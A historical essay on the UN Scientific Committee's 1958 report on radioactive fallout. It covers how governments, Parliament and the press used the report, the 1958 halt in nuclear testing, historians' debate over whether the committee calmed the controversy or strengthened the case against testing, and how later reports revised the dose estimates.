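Printing the drafts probably helped to make the report unanimous, because members whose drafts failed could vote for a document that included their dissent. It also makes the unanimity less impressive. Sievert maintained that the members had disagreed mainly about their terms of reference and agreed on all the science. This is convincing for the Soviet draft, since a demand for a halt was arguably outside the Committee's mandate. It is less convincing for the Indian draft, because the main source of contamination is a question of fact, which the Committee had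 more or less answered in its own report. Publishing a 5 to 5 vote on it made a fairly plain finding look doubtful. The footnote listed the votes by country, as in any political committee of the UN.

The Committee sent the report to the Secretary-General on 13 June 1958, the last day of the session. The members for France and the United Arab Republic had both just adopted it. That day the United Arab Republic's member, Dr A. Halawani, also put on record a warning that paragraph 54 did not include. France was considering nuclear tests in the Sahara, and Halawani said that the desert's sandstorms would expose the countries of Africa to a grave danger of contamination.

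## How governments and the press used the 1958 report

The Secretary-General released the Committee's report on 10 August 1958, about eight weeks after receiving it. Several governments had made plans for it by then. The Americans started in May, when Henry Cabot Lodge warned Washington in a secret telegram that the report would make nuclear testing harder to defend.

### Lodge's warning

In his telegram, which is in the U.S. State Department's files, Lodge wrote that few of the report's facts were entirely new and that many came from the National Academy's 1956 report. He thought they would matter more this time because the UN's name would give them worldwide attention and authority. He knew that people received much more radiation from medicine and nature than from fallout, but he did not expect the comparison to help, because people would object to any danger from the tests, "no matter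 how small".

He listed the passages that he feared the press or other governments would quote out of context. They included the higher marrow doses of rice eaters, the sensitivity of children and embryos, and the possible effects on intelligence and lifespan. He also gave the draft's estimates of the yearly harm if testing continued:

| Effect | Cases a year, worldwide |
|---|---|
| Leukaemia | 2,000–30,000 |
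| Bone tumours | 6,000–170,000 |
| Major genetic defects | 1,000–120,000 |

Lodge marked these figures as tentative and noted that they rested on the "most disadvantageous assumptions" in the report. They were certainly high, and the top figure for leukaemia was about six times the highest in the secretariat's working paper of June. The largest number was for bone tumours, which scientists had reported only after very large doses, so a threshold was quite plausible.

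Lodge considered two replies to the critics and found both weak. The first was that the defence of the West justified some radiation. He doubted that this would persuade many people, because they thought the United States was already ahead in atomic weapons and because most of the military benefits were secret. The second was that the estimates were highly uncertain. He expected critics to answer that any error should be on the safe side. The Committee itself made much the same argument when it called for caution.

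He therefore advised the department to settle its policy first. If the United States was moving towards suspending tests, it was of "overriding importance" to announce this before the report came out. If not, it needed to have a constructive answer ready. He did not say why the timing mattered so much, but a government that changed policy after the release would have seemed to be giving in to the report.

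Twelve days earlier, in another telegram from USUN, the American mission to the UN, Lodge had proposed that officials stop calling the hazard negligible, explain the possible harm frankly, publish worldwide measurements promptly and back the Committee's scientific conclusions. The Soviet Union had finished a series of tests just as the United States was starting one, so it could portray the United States as "the apologist for fallout". Lodge's reasons were partly tactical, since he thought the Soviet Union might not really have stopped testing and the United States might one day want to oppose Soviet tests.

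Spiegel, a State Department official, disagreed. In *Memorandum for the Files by Spiegel*, he wrote that "negligible" was "a good word" and described the situation accurately. He expected the report to cause few difficulties because its facts and conclusions were similar to those of the American and British reports of 1956. He also admitted that the Americans were almost a year behind in analysing fallout samples, so they could hardly have published the data as promptly as Lodge wanted.

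The two men agreed that the report contained little new, so they were really arguing about whether it mattered who published it.

### Waiting for the UN

Before the report was published, British ministers cited the UN Committee's work when answering questions in Parliament about fallout, according to Hansard (1958). On 30 January 1958, a member asked when the Medical Research Council would next report on fallout, and R. A. Butler, the Home Secretary, pointed to the Committee's progress. The prime minister, Harold Macmillan, gave a similar answer on 3 April when a member asked about leukaemia and bone cancer. On 21 April, another member complained that the council's report was almost two years out of date and asked for an update every six months. Macmillan refused, saying the Committee would report by July.

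This let ministers postpone awkward questions, but it also led everyone to see the UN report as the one to wait for. In Hansard's *Atomic Radiation United Nations Committee*, the Labour member Stephen Swingler suggested that the report should be one of the principal documents at the summit talks then under discussion. Macmillan still gave the government's own answer in late June, telling the House that, on the advice he had, radiation levels were no danger to the population, though he preferred to leave the technical language to the experts. James Griffiths replied, according to Hansard, that people wanted reassurance and hoped the report would allow Macmillan to give it.

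The Labour member Fenner Brockway quoted the report's figures in Parliament before the report itself arrived there. According to Hansard, he said on 1 July that the tests might eventually cause 30,000 cases of leukaemia and 120,000 major genetic defects a year. He took the figures from references to the report in UN proceedings. They match the highest figures in Lodge's telegram, but Brockway left out the low ends of the ranges and the assumptions behind them. When he called them facts, other members shouted "Facts?" He also claimed that there was already evidence of a very serious increase in leukaemia. If he meant an increase due to fallout, the Committee had no such evidence.

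Macmillan could only answer that the UN had not published the report. A month later, the government had invited the Medical Research Council to comment on the report as soon as the council had time to consider it (Hansard, 1 August). The council's statement, which Hansard (1960) identifies as Command Paper 508, went to Parliament before the end of August and gave ministers a British assessment of the international report to rely on.

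### The headline

The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed the N.Z. Press Association's dispatch on page 9 on 11 August, under the headline "Stopping A-Tests Would Benefit Health". The headline came from the clause that had worried Lodge. The correspondent opened with the same point, and only later quoted the passage in which the Committee also listed avoiding unnecessary medical and industrial exposure.

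The rest of the dispatch was careful. It included the Committee's statement that the decisions lay outside its work, the votes on the rival drafts, and the warnings that the estimates might be too low or too high. But it omitted the comparison with background radiation. The correspondent reported that natural radiation and fallout both reached the whole population but gave no doses, so readers could not tell that fallout was much the smaller of the two. He gave no casualty estimates either, so readers would have known that ending the tests would improve health, but not by how much.

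The headline was accurate, though it singled out one of several measures. It supports Lodge's forecast over Spiegel's, at least for one newspaper. But the report competed with other news. On 11 August, The Straits Times (1958) in Singapore gave front-page space to diplomacy over Lebanon and Jordan ahead of an emergency session of the General Assembly.

A report could get headlines that officials disliked without having the UN's name on it. On 13 June 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission (1956) wrote to President Eisenhower to reassure him after what it called "misleading headlines" in the Washington Post about the National Academy's report. It quoted the Academy's statement that the fallout dose was small compared with background. So Lodge may have been right about the headlines but overestimated how much they depended on the UN's name.

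### The halt in testing

The three testing powers all stopped within three months of the release, which makes it tempting to credit the report. The order of events in 1958 was:

- **31 March:** The Soviet Union, having finished a series of tests, announces that it will suspend testing.
- **28 April:** Britain explodes a hydrogen bomb near Christmas Island in the Pacific. The Americans begin their own Pacific series, Hardtack, at about the same time.
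- **May:** Lewis Strauss discusses tests without fallout with John Foster Dulles.
- **1 July:** Scientists from four Western and four communist countries meet in Geneva to study how to detect secret tests.
- **10 August:** The UN releases the Committee's report.
- **17 August:** Britain announces that it will shortly resume testing at Christmas Island.
- **21 August:** The Geneva scientists finish, having agreed unanimously that a workable system of detection is technically feasible.
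- **22 August:** Eisenhower offers to negotiate a suspension and to stop testing for a year from the start of the talks, unless the Soviet Union resumes.
- **29 August:** The Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, agrees to begin negotiations on the date Eisenhower proposed.
- **31 October:** Negotiations open in Geneva. The Americans and British have stopped testing. The Soviet Union, which resumed in the autumn, carries out its last tests in early November.

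Fear of fallout affected American officials before the report appeared. *Memorandum of Conversation between John Foster Dulles and Strauss* records that Strauss thought the government might be able to announce, before Hardtack ended, that all future tests would take place under conditions that ensured no fallout. This was quite a change from 1954, when he had called fallout harmless. Strauss gave Dulles a paper from the commission's General Advisory Committee. Another printing of the record, *Memorandum of Conversation Between Secretary of State Dulles and the Chairman*, dates the paper to 7 May.

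The advisers thought most popular arguments against testing were exaggerated and unsound, but they warned that a crisis was approaching because even many sincere scientists were uneasy. They proposed moving most tests underground. The Western powers would also restrict their atmospheric tests to a combined one megaton of fission a year if the Soviet Union accepted a similar limit. The advisers claimed that the world's stock of fallout would then stop growing.

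The arithmetic supports that claim. Two megatons of fission a year, one for each side, would produce about 200,000 curies of strontium-90, or 0.4 millicuries per square kilometre of the earth's surface. The UN secretariat's figures imply a combined total of about 20 millicuries per square kilometre on the ground and in the stratosphere at the end of 1958. About 0.5 millicuries of that would decay in a year, slightly more than the tests would add.

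Neither the advisers nor Dulles mentioned the UN report. They were responding to the same public fear that the Committee had been set up to address, and they might have done so even without the Committee. Lodge's telegram is better evidence of the report's influence because it shows an ambassador urging a decision on testing with the release date in mind, although it shows only what he advised.

The government did not follow his timetable. Eisenhower made his offer twelve days after the release and one day after the Geneva scientists finished. According to the Atomic Energy Commission, he proposed a suspension and an international control system, which the scientists had just declared feasible. Their report is therefore the more obvious reason for the date. It may not have been the reason for the decision, because The Singapore Free Press (1958) reported from Washington on 21 August that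 the United States had already decided on a temporary suspension.

Eisenhower's offer also went further than the Committee's health argument required. He could have ended the contamination by moving the tests underground, as the advisers suggested. They had agreed unanimously that going beyond a two-year halt to above-ground tests would seriously endanger American security, but he offered to stop all tests for a year. This suggests that he was thinking about an agreement with the Soviet Union at least as much as about fallout.

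The Singapore Free Press (1958) reported that Britain announced on 17 August, a week after the report's release, that it would resume testing. Britain had a member on the Committee and knew its conclusion, so the announcement is evidence that the report had no immediate effect in London. The report may still have made a long-term return to testing harder to defend, but the sequence of events is not enough to establish that.

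### What governments quoted

The Atomic Energy Commission commented favourably on the report when it came out, but was less straightforward in its summary of the June session. It quoted the conclusion that all steps to minimise people's exposure "will act to the benefit of human health", then went straight to the statement that controlling the sources was outside the Committee's work. It left out the sentence in between, which named ending contamination by nuclear explosions as one of those steps. It did mention that the Committee had voted down the Soviet call for a halt to tests. Each quotation was accurate, but someone who read only the summary would have badly misunderstood the Committee's position on tests.

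Macmillan relied on the report's comparison of doses. On 4 November the Labour member John Rankin quoted the warning about a slow rise in radioactivity and asked Macmillan to say that tests should stop for ever. According to Hansard, Macmillan answered that the report showed the dose from fallout to be "minute compared with other causes". He mentioned rocks, luminous watches, television sets and the X-ray machines that shops used to fit shoes.

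"Minute" was a fair word for the British. The Committee estimated the marrow dose from past tests at about 2 per cent of the natural dose for people living on milk, but about 14 per cent for people living on rice. Rankin accepted everything Macmillan had said about other sources of radiation and asked whether it was wise to add to them by political decisions, which was close to the Committee's own reasoning. Macmillan said it was not, but that the matter had to be seen as a whole, and that he hoped for an agreement to abolish the tests.

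Philip Noel-Baker then asked whether the Committee had worked from incomplete information, since the new chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission had admitted that the United States carried out 32 tests in 1957, not the 16 it had declared. Macmillan said no, without explaining why. He had a reasonable case, because the Committee mainly used measurements of fallout that had landed in collection pots and soil, which would include strontium from undeclared tests. When Noel-Baker asked whether he had seen Linus Pauling's evidence, Macmillan offered to read it but said he must rely on the Medical Research Council's view of the UN report.

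### The December debate

The First Committee discussed the report at four meetings from 5 to 8 December 1958, when none of the three powers was testing. According to the UN General Assembly's record, the American delegate, Barco, praised the report at length at the first meeting without mentioning test explosions. He recommended it to doctors, engineers, safety experts and governments that controlled atomic energy. He said its dose figures agreed closely with the National Academy's and repeated the report's warning about wide margins of uncertainty. He also said that the United States had supplied about 20 per cent of UNSCEAR's papers, helped to set up 94 monitoring facilities in 14 countries and analysed some 25,000 samples. Barco did part of what Lodge had asked for in May, in that he backed UNSCEAR and did not call fallout negligible, but he did not deplore the harm.

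The Soviet delegate, Valerian Zorin, spoke mostly about nuclear tests. He claimed that the Committee had found it "imperative" to halt contamination by nuclear explosions, although it had written only that this would benefit health. He also said that, according to the Committee's findings, continued testing could cause 3,750,000 cases of leukaemia, bone cancer and serious genetic damage within one generation.

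Zorin did not explain his total, but the highest draft figures for leukaemia and genetic defects in Lodge's telegram give the same number over 25 years: (30,000 + 120,000) × 25 = 3,750,000. If he used those figures, he left out bone tumours. The lowest draft figures give (2,000 + 1,000) × 25 = 75,000, one-fiftieth of his total. So Zorin probably took the top of a very wide range and presented it as the Committee's finding.

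He was selective about geography as well. He said that the Americans tested in spring and summer, when the winds carried fallout towards Asia, and that rice eaters absorbed far more strontium than Europeans and North Americans, a point that came from the Committee. He criticised only American tests and possible French ones in the Sahara. Sweden's delegate, Rolf Sievert, told the same meeting that his country had registered unusually large amounts of fallout in the previous few months. The Soviet Union had been testing in the Arctic during that time.

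India had been the first country to propose a standstill, but its delegate, Lall, said less about ending tests than one might expect. He valued the estimates of harm because no international document had contained such figures before, and he noted that the Committee had repeatedly stressed the need to reduce radiation despite its uncertainty. He was also the most critical of the data. He said that a few countries had supplied most of them, that they were "grossly inadequate" for worldwide averages, and that countries disagreed considerably about the strontium deposits in the heavily populated northern latitudes. He proposed an intensive effort to collect more data.

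South Africa's delegate, Fourie, read the report as showing that much of the existing hazard came from medical, industrial and other civil uses of radioactive materials. He concluded that the International Atomic Energy Agency should keep the main responsibility for safety standards.

The vote on 8 December was unanimous despite these differences. Twelve of the Committee's fifteen members sponsored the resolution. Brazil, Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union did not, though Zorin supported it. The text that the UN General Assembly printed that day commended the report and urged everyone concerned to "take note" of the views in it, which committed nobody to anything. The sponsors, including India, also asked the Committee to report "as appropriate". In 1955 India had helped to remove almost the same phrase so that the Committee would report every year.

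The Secretary-General had suggested that the UN might set up an international monitoring service or laboratory, which would have reduced the Committee's dependence on governments for data. Zorin said this would distract the Committee from its important tasks. The American member, Shields Warren, had told the Secretary-General in June that the Committee's work should be "deliberative rather than operational", and France and South Africa opposed new activities that would duplicate those of other agencies. The resolution included neither the monitoring service nor the laboratory.

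## Whether the committee calmed the controversy or strengthened the case against testing

By the end of 1958, American, Soviet and Indian delegates had all found something useful in the Committee's report. Some historians think that governments used the Committee to calm the public and delay a test ban. Others think that its work helped to destroy the claim that fallout was acceptable. United Nations agencies go further and credit it with preparing the ground for the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, in which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain gave up all but underground nuclear tests.

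### Reassurance and delay

Soraya Boudia, a historian of science, argues that political leaders used UNSCEAR and other international bodies of radiation experts mainly to restore public trust. In her view, setting up the Committee also delayed a ban on tests, the more radical remedy that activists wanted. She thinks public protest, American foreign policy and the scientists' own interest in research and professional standing all helped to build the international system for managing radiation, so she does not treat it as simply a plot by the nuclear powers.

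Lindee and colleagues cite her point that exposure limits were the cornerstone of that system. Scientists could not say whether a small dose is dangerous. A limit is useful to officials because it replaces that question with whether a reading is below a certain number, which anyone with a counter can check. UNSCEAR set no limits itself, but the bodies that did could draw on its estimates.

Boudia's argument is hard to dismiss because the sponsors stood to gain no matter what the Committee found, without bribing or threatening any scientist. While the scientists worked, governments could ask their critics to wait. If the scientists found little harm, testing could go on. If they found more, they would still present it alongside X-rays and natural radiation and leave the decision to governments. But because the argument fits every possible outcome, it doesn't explain any of them very well,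 and it has to be tested against evidence that could show it is wrong.

Herran also thinks that governments tried to control the Committee's scientific debate, and that espionage was one of their motives. In his account, the Committee's structure reflected tension over disarmament, ambitions for surveillance, and a wish to play down an international effort to learn more about fallout. The point about surveillance is well founded, but it does not settle whether the Committee calmed the controversy, because intelligence agencies and critics of testing both want many monitoring stations and accurate readings.

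### How reassurance backfired

In *Political Fallout*, Higuchi agrees with much of this. He writes that the United States and Britain sponsored a purely technical committee to keep fallout separate from the question of a test ban, and that they used their superior research resources to guide it towards a reassuring conclusion. But his account of the result is very different. Scientists, governments and protesters around the world fought over how uncertain the science was, how much harm people should have to accept and what governments should do about it. In the end, the testing powers could no longer present fallout as acceptable.

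An effort to reassure the Japanese public in 1954 backfired. After the Bravo test, Higuchi writes, the Japanese authorities checked tuna against the most stringent standards available, with the support of the American government and the tuna industry, so that consumers would trust the fish that passed. But under such strict standards, inspectors kept finding contaminated tuna, and the panic spread across the country. American and Japanese officials then turned to their scientists, who introduced the idea of a permissible dose to defuse the crisis.

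The Committee adopted a guideline, proposed by its Western members, that fallout surveys should concentrate on milk and dairy products as the main route by which strontium-90 reached people. Japanese scientists thought this ignored Asian diets. They tested the local diet and found much more contamination in brown rice than in milk. The Japanese delegation reported in 1958 that it had worked with the Indians, "as the same rice eaters", to confront the "milk-drinking" Western members.

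The discovery raised the estimates of leukaemia considerably. It also mattered politically, because it supported the argument that Asians were the victims of Western nuclear weapons.

Soviet physicists and geneticists also challenged the American and British scientists. Their work suited the Soviet government, which was campaigning for a test ban. By explaining how fallout caused mutations, the geneticists also defended their discipline at home, where the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected modern genetics, still had official support. These motives don't make the evidence wrong, but scientists on both sides had reasons to emphasise the findings they did.

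### The UN's claim about the treaty

The strongest praise comes from the UN itself. UNEP's *Radiation Effects and Sources*, a 2016 booklet for general readers from the UN Environment Programme, credits the Committee's first report with having "laid the scientific grounds" for negotiating the treaty. The programme provides the Committee's secretariat, so it was praising a body it helps to run. An anniversary article, IAEA's *UNSCEAR*, uses much the same phrase but credits both the 1958 and 1962 reports.

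Neither the booklet's foreword nor the article cites a negotiator or a diplomatic document, and the two UN bodies repeat the same phrase, so their statements are not two separate pieces of evidence. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, claimed in 2006 that the Committee's reports had "prompted significant worldwide reductions in radiation exposure". Lindee and colleagues call his praise of the Committee "hyperbolic".

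The UN's claim is reasonable if it means only that negotiators in 1963 did not need to argue about whether fallout travelled around the world or how to calculate a dose, because scientists from all three countries had endorsed the same account of those matters. The claim is much more doubtful if it means that the three governments stopped testing in the open air because of the report.

### What each account predicts

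The accounts are easier to compare if one asks what each would lead a historian to expect. The expectations below are deliberately simple.

| | If the Committee mainly calmed the controversy | If it mainly strengthened the case against testing |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' aims | Reassurance, delay or both | At least some founders wanted to restrain testing |
| 1956 to August 1958 | Governments put off a halt because they were waiting for the report | Governments tested or stopped for other reasons |
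| Demand for a ban after the report | It weakened | It held steady or grew |
| Officials' arguments after the report | They stayed the same | Officials had to abandon some of them |

The row on aims cannot decide the matter alone, because people often fail to get what they want from a committee.

### What the founders wanted

There is good evidence that the American sponsors wanted to reassure people, since Lodge announced that testing was no threat to health in the same speech in which he proposed the study. The evidence that they wanted to delay a ban is weaker. The resolution gave the Committee until July 1958, about two and a half years, whereas the National Academy took roughly fifteen months over its report. But UNSCEAR plausibly needed the extra time because it had to collect measurements from around the world. A government that only wanted to stall would also have preferred an inquiry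 with no deadline.

Higuchi traces the idea for the Committee to the scientists' movement, which proposed a UN study of fallout as a step towards international regulation of tests. The American and British sponsors got a narrow mandate and most of the seats, but they had to share the Committee with governments, including India's and the Soviet Union's, that wanted something else from it. They also invited experts to examine official claims that fallout was safe, which risked exposing any weaknesses in those claims.

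### Whether waiting delayed a halt

Governments used the Committee to postpone discussion. Wadsworth told the Assembly in November 1957 to wait for the report before deciding on further steps, and British ministers told Parliament much the same in early 1958.

It is hard to find a government that would have stopped testing if it had not been waiting for the committee's report. Western governments had reasons to go on testing that did not depend on how much leukaemia fallout might cause. In the American presidential election of 1956, the Democratic candidate, Adlai Stevenson, called for an end to hydrogen bomb tests. President Eisenhower rejected the idea mainly because of national security and the difficulty of checking that the Soviet Union had stopped. In August 1957 the Western powers offered to suspend tests for a year, but only as part of a package that included an end to making nuclear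 material for weapons. Britain was still developing its hydrogen bomb at the time.

The Soviet Union announced its suspension of tests more than four months before the report came out. This suggests that the Committee was not holding up a halt, since governments waiting for its conclusions would probably have read them before acting.

Under the linear assumption, every further year of tests added to the eventual number of victims, so Boudia's charge deserves an answer even if the delay was short. The evidence so far shows that the Committee delayed debate in the Assembly and in Parliament, but it does not establish that the Committee delayed the end of the tests.

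### Demand for a ban after the report

It is hard to tell how the report affected public demand for an end to testing, because the testing powers suspended their tests soon after it appeared in August 1958. A campaigner who stopped protesting in November might have been reassured by the report or satisfied with the moratorium.

People did not stop worrying about fallout, though. According to Higuchi, scientists and citizens in the United States and Britain began testing local food and drink between 1958 and 1960 because they resented the government's control of information. Some of the worst radioactive "hot spots" were in places with a tradition of political dissent, such as Minnesota and Wales. The surveys found unusually contaminated wheat and milk, and officials had to admit that their assurances lacked an adequate scientific basis.

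UNSCEAR's worldwide averages left room for concern about local hot spots, because a mother in Minnesota could learn almost nothing from them about the milk her family drank. An official could not dismiss her concern by saying that small doses were probably harmless. Even if doses below some threshold did no harm, the hot spots were where people might exceed it.

Local surveys are therefore good evidence that the report did not calm everyone, but weaker evidence that it made people more determined to ban tests. The citizens who collected the samples distrusted official information and might have collected them without any UN report. The Soviet Union and the United States had also tested heavily in 1958, and debris was still coming down from the stratosphere, so there was more fallout to find.

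The argument grew sharper when testing resumed in 1961. Higuchi describes how antinuclear activists put children and contaminated milk at the centre of their campaign, while American and British officials deepened public distrust by refusing to take countermeasures. Some countermeasures would have been simple. For example, dairies could have turned fresh milk into powder and stored it for a few weeks while the iodine-131 decayed. Officials may have been reluctant because ordering this would have meant admitting that the milk was dangerous.

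### Which arguments officials lost

The change in what officials were willing to say in public is the best evidence that the Committee did not serve mainly to reassure. Higuchi writes that before 1954 the American, British and Soviet governments treated the danger to the general public as a risk of acute illness near the test site. By that definition, worldwide fallout was hardly a health problem. By June 1958, scientists from the same three governments had approved a report about leukaemia and genetic defects across the world and in future generations.

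Some of the older arguments did not last. Strauss had called fallout harmless in 1954, but by December 1958 the American delegate to the UN avoided even the word "negligible". The advice to wait for the Committee's findings no longer applied once it had reported. Officials also found it harder to insist that critics prove the harm, because the Committee had asked for caution in case the estimates were too low.

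The comparison with natural radiation lasted much better. Macmillan used it in Parliament that November, and the report gave him new figures for it. Officials could also still argue that national defence was worth the risk, but this argument conceded that there was a risk, and Lodge had doubted that it would persuade many people.

Higuchi writes that opponents of a ban also began to promise cleaner weapons during the controversy over the 1956 reports. They borrowed their critics' language and presented the "clean bomb" as a technical answer to contamination. This was risky because calling one bomb clean implied that the others were dirty. The tactic began two years before UNSCEAR reported, so the Committee cannot be the only cause of the change in official language.

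### What the 1956 reports had already done

UNSCEAR may not deserve much credit, because the American and British reports had already made most of the scientific case. Higuchi argues that those reports had a larger political effect than their contents might suggest. The two committees that wrote them were similarly reassuring about genetic damage but disagreed strongly about the cancer risk from strontium-90. Once the public could see that official experts disagreed, advocates of arms control in both countries began to demand a suspension of tests as a precaution.

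Even if disagreement among experts strengthened the case against testing in 1956, the Committee's unanimous report in 1958 did not have to weaken it. The 1956 disagreement had damaged an official reassurance. The 1958 report gave no such reassurance, and in it the Committee agreed that ending contamination would benefit health, so its unanimity did little to help the testing governments.

Unlike the national committees, UNSCEAR published estimates of harm for the whole world, showed that people who ate mainly rice received higher doses, and obtained the agreement of scientists from communist, Asian and Latin American countries. Indian and Japanese critics no longer had to rely on an American report about Americans. This probably mattered more at the UN than in Washington, where officials such as Spiegel thought UNSCEAR's report contained little new.

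### Why testing resumed, and why it stopped

The report did not make atmospheric testing impossible. In September 1961 the Soviet Union, which had asked the Committee to demand an immediate halt, abruptly ended the moratorium by testing in the atmosphere again, and the United States followed. The largest Soviet bomb that autumn released about 50 megatons, as much as Sakharov had assumed for all the tests up to 1958.

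The committee may still have made atmospheric testing harder to defend. Higuchi finds that some leaders and scientific advisers still considered fallout morally objectionable even while they treated the tests as a matter of national security. Soviet scientists were torn between the two concerns and developed ways of testing underground. The tests of 1961 and 1962 show that concern about fallout could be overruled inside a government, but they do not show that nobody raised it, because a politician can believe that an action is harmful and do it anyway.

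The need to detect cheating is another possible explanation for the treaty. In early 1963 the United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory to check for secret underground tests, and the Soviet Union offered two or three. The two governments and Britain then left underground tests out of the treaty and banned the others, which they could detect without inspectors. The networks that measured strontium-90 for UNSCEAR could also help detect banned tests.

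Concerns about health and about detecting tests both favoured the same treaty, so their influence is hard to separate, but they explain somewhat different parts of it. The dispute over inspections explains why underground tests stayed legal. The danger from fallout, together with both superpowers' wish to improve relations after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, better explains why a ban on the other tests was worth having even though governments could keep improving their weapons by testing underground.

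The text of the treaty supports this. It banned any underground explosion that spread radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders, and in the preamble the three governments said they wanted "to put an end to the contamination of man's environment". That wording closely resembles the Committee's 1958 wording about ending "contamination of the environment". The resemblance may reflect the Committee's influence, although two groups writing about fallout could easily have chosen the same words.

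Higuchi concludes that an arms control measure had come to serve two purposes, limiting both the arms race and pollution. He also sees a lasting rule against fallout, because no newly declared nuclear country has ever tested in the atmosphere. That record is impressive, but health is not the only possible reason for it. Testing underground also keeps debris away from foreign intelligence agencies, which could use it to learn about the bomb.

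### Calm about reactors, alarm about bombs

The simplest way to reconcile Boudia and Higuchi is that governments used the Committee to put off debate until its report came out in August 1958, and their critics used the report afterwards. The evidence supports this account fairly well, but not the further claim that the wait delayed an end to testing. The delay may even have helped the critics, because ministers who kept telling people to wait for the UN implied that its opinion would be worth having.

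Both historians could also be right, but about different sources of radiation. Boudia writes about a system of expertise and regulation that covers reactors, hospitals and factories as well as bombs. The Committee had objected only to "unnecessary" exposure from peaceful uses, so someone who accepted its whole conclusion could oppose the tests and feel comfortable with a nuclear power station. Higuchi himself concludes that the fallout dispute reinforced a perceived difference between the risks of military and civilian atomic energy. Reassurance may therefore have worked quite well for civilian uses, even though it failed for weapons.

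The treaty calmed the controversy, but as Lindee and colleagues point out, it drove most testing underground rather than ending it. Higuchi argues that this hid the arms race's harm to health and the environment from the public, and that the dispute had done little for the people the tests harmed directly. The secretariat's worldwide totals also left out people close to the explosions. Campaigners had won on worldwide fallout, and governments could go on developing weapons with much less public opposition.

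### Papers that could settle the dispute

Historians who read mostly American and British files will learn more about what the Americans and British intended than about how other members resisted. The Japanese delegation's reports, in the Diplomatic Archives in Tokyo, describe Committee discussions that neither the official UN records nor American and British cables mention. Higuchi also uses Russian sources, which may partly explain why he finds more resistance than historians who emphasise the sponsors. Reports home from the Indian, Swedish, Brazilian and Egyptian members would be especially valuable, because the working groups took no official minutes.

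Showing whether UNSCEAR delayed a halt to testing requires evidence from inside governments. Foreign Office messages to and from the British delegation in August and November 1955 survive in the National Archives in London. If officials there or in Washington wrote that a scientific committee would hold off demands for a ban until 1958, Boudia would have direct proof that delay was intended. Proving that the Committee caused a delay would take further evidence, such as a cabinet paper from 1956 or 1957 showing that ministers considered suspending tests and decided to wait for UNSCEAR. If the cabinet papers from those years cover only inspections and unfinished warheads, the Committee probably did not delay a halt.

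The most useful evidence of whether the report changed public demand for a test ban would be opinion polls that used the same question before and after its release in August 1958, preferably in Japan and India as well as in the testing countries. The wording would have to match, because support for a ban "if the Russians agree" is different from support for stopping unilaterally. Drafts of official speeches could show whether officials removed the word "negligible" because of the report or because public opinion had already made it embarrassing.

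The UN's claim about the treaty would need evidence from records of the July 1963 negotiations in Moscow. A briefing paper that used the Committee's estimates to argue for a ban on atmospheric tests would support it. So would a 1961 Soviet paper showing that officials weighed those estimates, even though they then resumed testing.

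## How later reports revised the 1958 estimates

Readers can check the 1958 estimates against later ones because the Committee went on studying fallout for decades. It published a second full report in 1962 and a shorter one in 1964. UNSCEAR's *Доклад Научного комитета Организации Объединенных Наций по действию атомной радиации* (1964), the Russian edition of the shorter report, gives several of the 1962 figures next to newer ones.

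The secretariat had worked out what would happen if tests stopped or continued at a steady rate. Governments instead paused testing for almost three years, and their tests between September 1961 and December 1962 then added about 5 million curies of strontium-90 to the stratosphere, which takes at least 50 megatons of fission. Long-lived fallout came down three times as fast in 1962 as in 1960 and 1961, and faster still in 1963. Food in the northern hemisphere was at least twice as contaminated in 1963 as in 1962.

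### Two years in the stratosphere instead of ten

The heavy fallout of 1963 let scientists see how quickly debris comes down. They found that this depends on height, with debris above 100 kilometres staying up for more than five years on average and debris in the lowest part of the stratosphere for less than one. UNSCEAR settled on a worldwide average of two years. The United Nations working paper of 1958 had used ten, and the estimates it cited ranged from about 5 to 14, so the later value was well below all of them.

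In 1964 the Committee remarked that its new figure for how long debris stays in the stratosphere hardly changed the strontium and caesium deposits it had predicted in 1962. That is right if scientists already know how much debris is in the stratosphere, because strontium-90 loses little activity in a few extra years. But in 1958 the secretariat had inferred that amount from the fallout rate. If debris stays up for two years, the same method gives 3 millicuries per square kilometre in the stratosphere instead of 15, and the total that would reach the ground drops from 17 to about 8. The secretariat therefore probably overestimated the strontium by about a factor of two.

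### The same bombs, counted again

The 1962 report covered tests from 1954 to 1960. Apart from a few French explosions in 1960, these were the tests the secretariat had assessed in 1958, so the two sets of doses are nearly comparable. The table gives dose commitments in millisieverts (mSv). One mSv is 100 millirem, and for fallout a rad and a rem are numerically the same.

| Tissue | 1958 paper, tests to 1958 | 1962 report, tests to 1960 | 1964 report, tests to 1962 | 1964 report, with all the carbon-14 |
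|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproductive organs | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 2.4 |
| Bone marrow | 0.6 (milk) to 3.6 (rice) | 0.75 | 1.63 | 3.3 |
| Cells lining the bone | not estimated | 1.16 | 2.57 | 5.3 |

The 1958 column leaves out carbon-14, and its marrow figures cover only strontium. Strontium contributed 0.33 mSv to the 1962 estimate of the marrow dose, about half the 1958 figure for milk drinkers and less than a tenth of the figure for rice eaters. Correcting the assumed time that fallout stayed in the stratosphere would lower the milk figure to 0.28 mSv, so this assumption could account for most of the error. It cannot by itself explain the error in the rice figure, which was also based on the assumption that people got all their calcium from rice.

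The 1958 estimate of the dose to the reproductive organs from stratospheric fallout matched the 1962 report, but partly by luck. The secretariat expected 0.24 mSv from this fallout, which was mainly caesium, and the caesium entries in the 1962 report also add up to 0.24. However, the same correction that improves the strontium estimate would cut the 1958 caesium estimate to 0.11, and the Committee decided in 1964 that its 1962 caesium doses had been somewhat too high. The secretariat also underestimated the dose from short-lived debris, allowing about 0.025 mSv over the five years, compared with 0.11 in the 1962 report.

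The 1958 working paper implied that carbon-14 from the tests held by then would give a dose of 0.4 to 0.8 mSv over all future time, and the later figure of 0.48 mSv fell within that range. But the next round of tests added so much that by July 1963 the air near the ground in the northern hemisphere contained 90 per cent as much artificial carbon-14 as natural. The total carbon-14 dose rose to 1.8 mSv, more than the reproductive organs received from all other fallout combined.

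The Committee's main totals left out most of the carbon-14 dose, as they had in 1958. The Committee now counted that dose only up to the year 2000, by which time people would have received most of the dose from other fallout. The totals therefore included only 0.13 mSv of the 1.8 mSv from carbon-14, and the other 93 per cent was left to a footnote.

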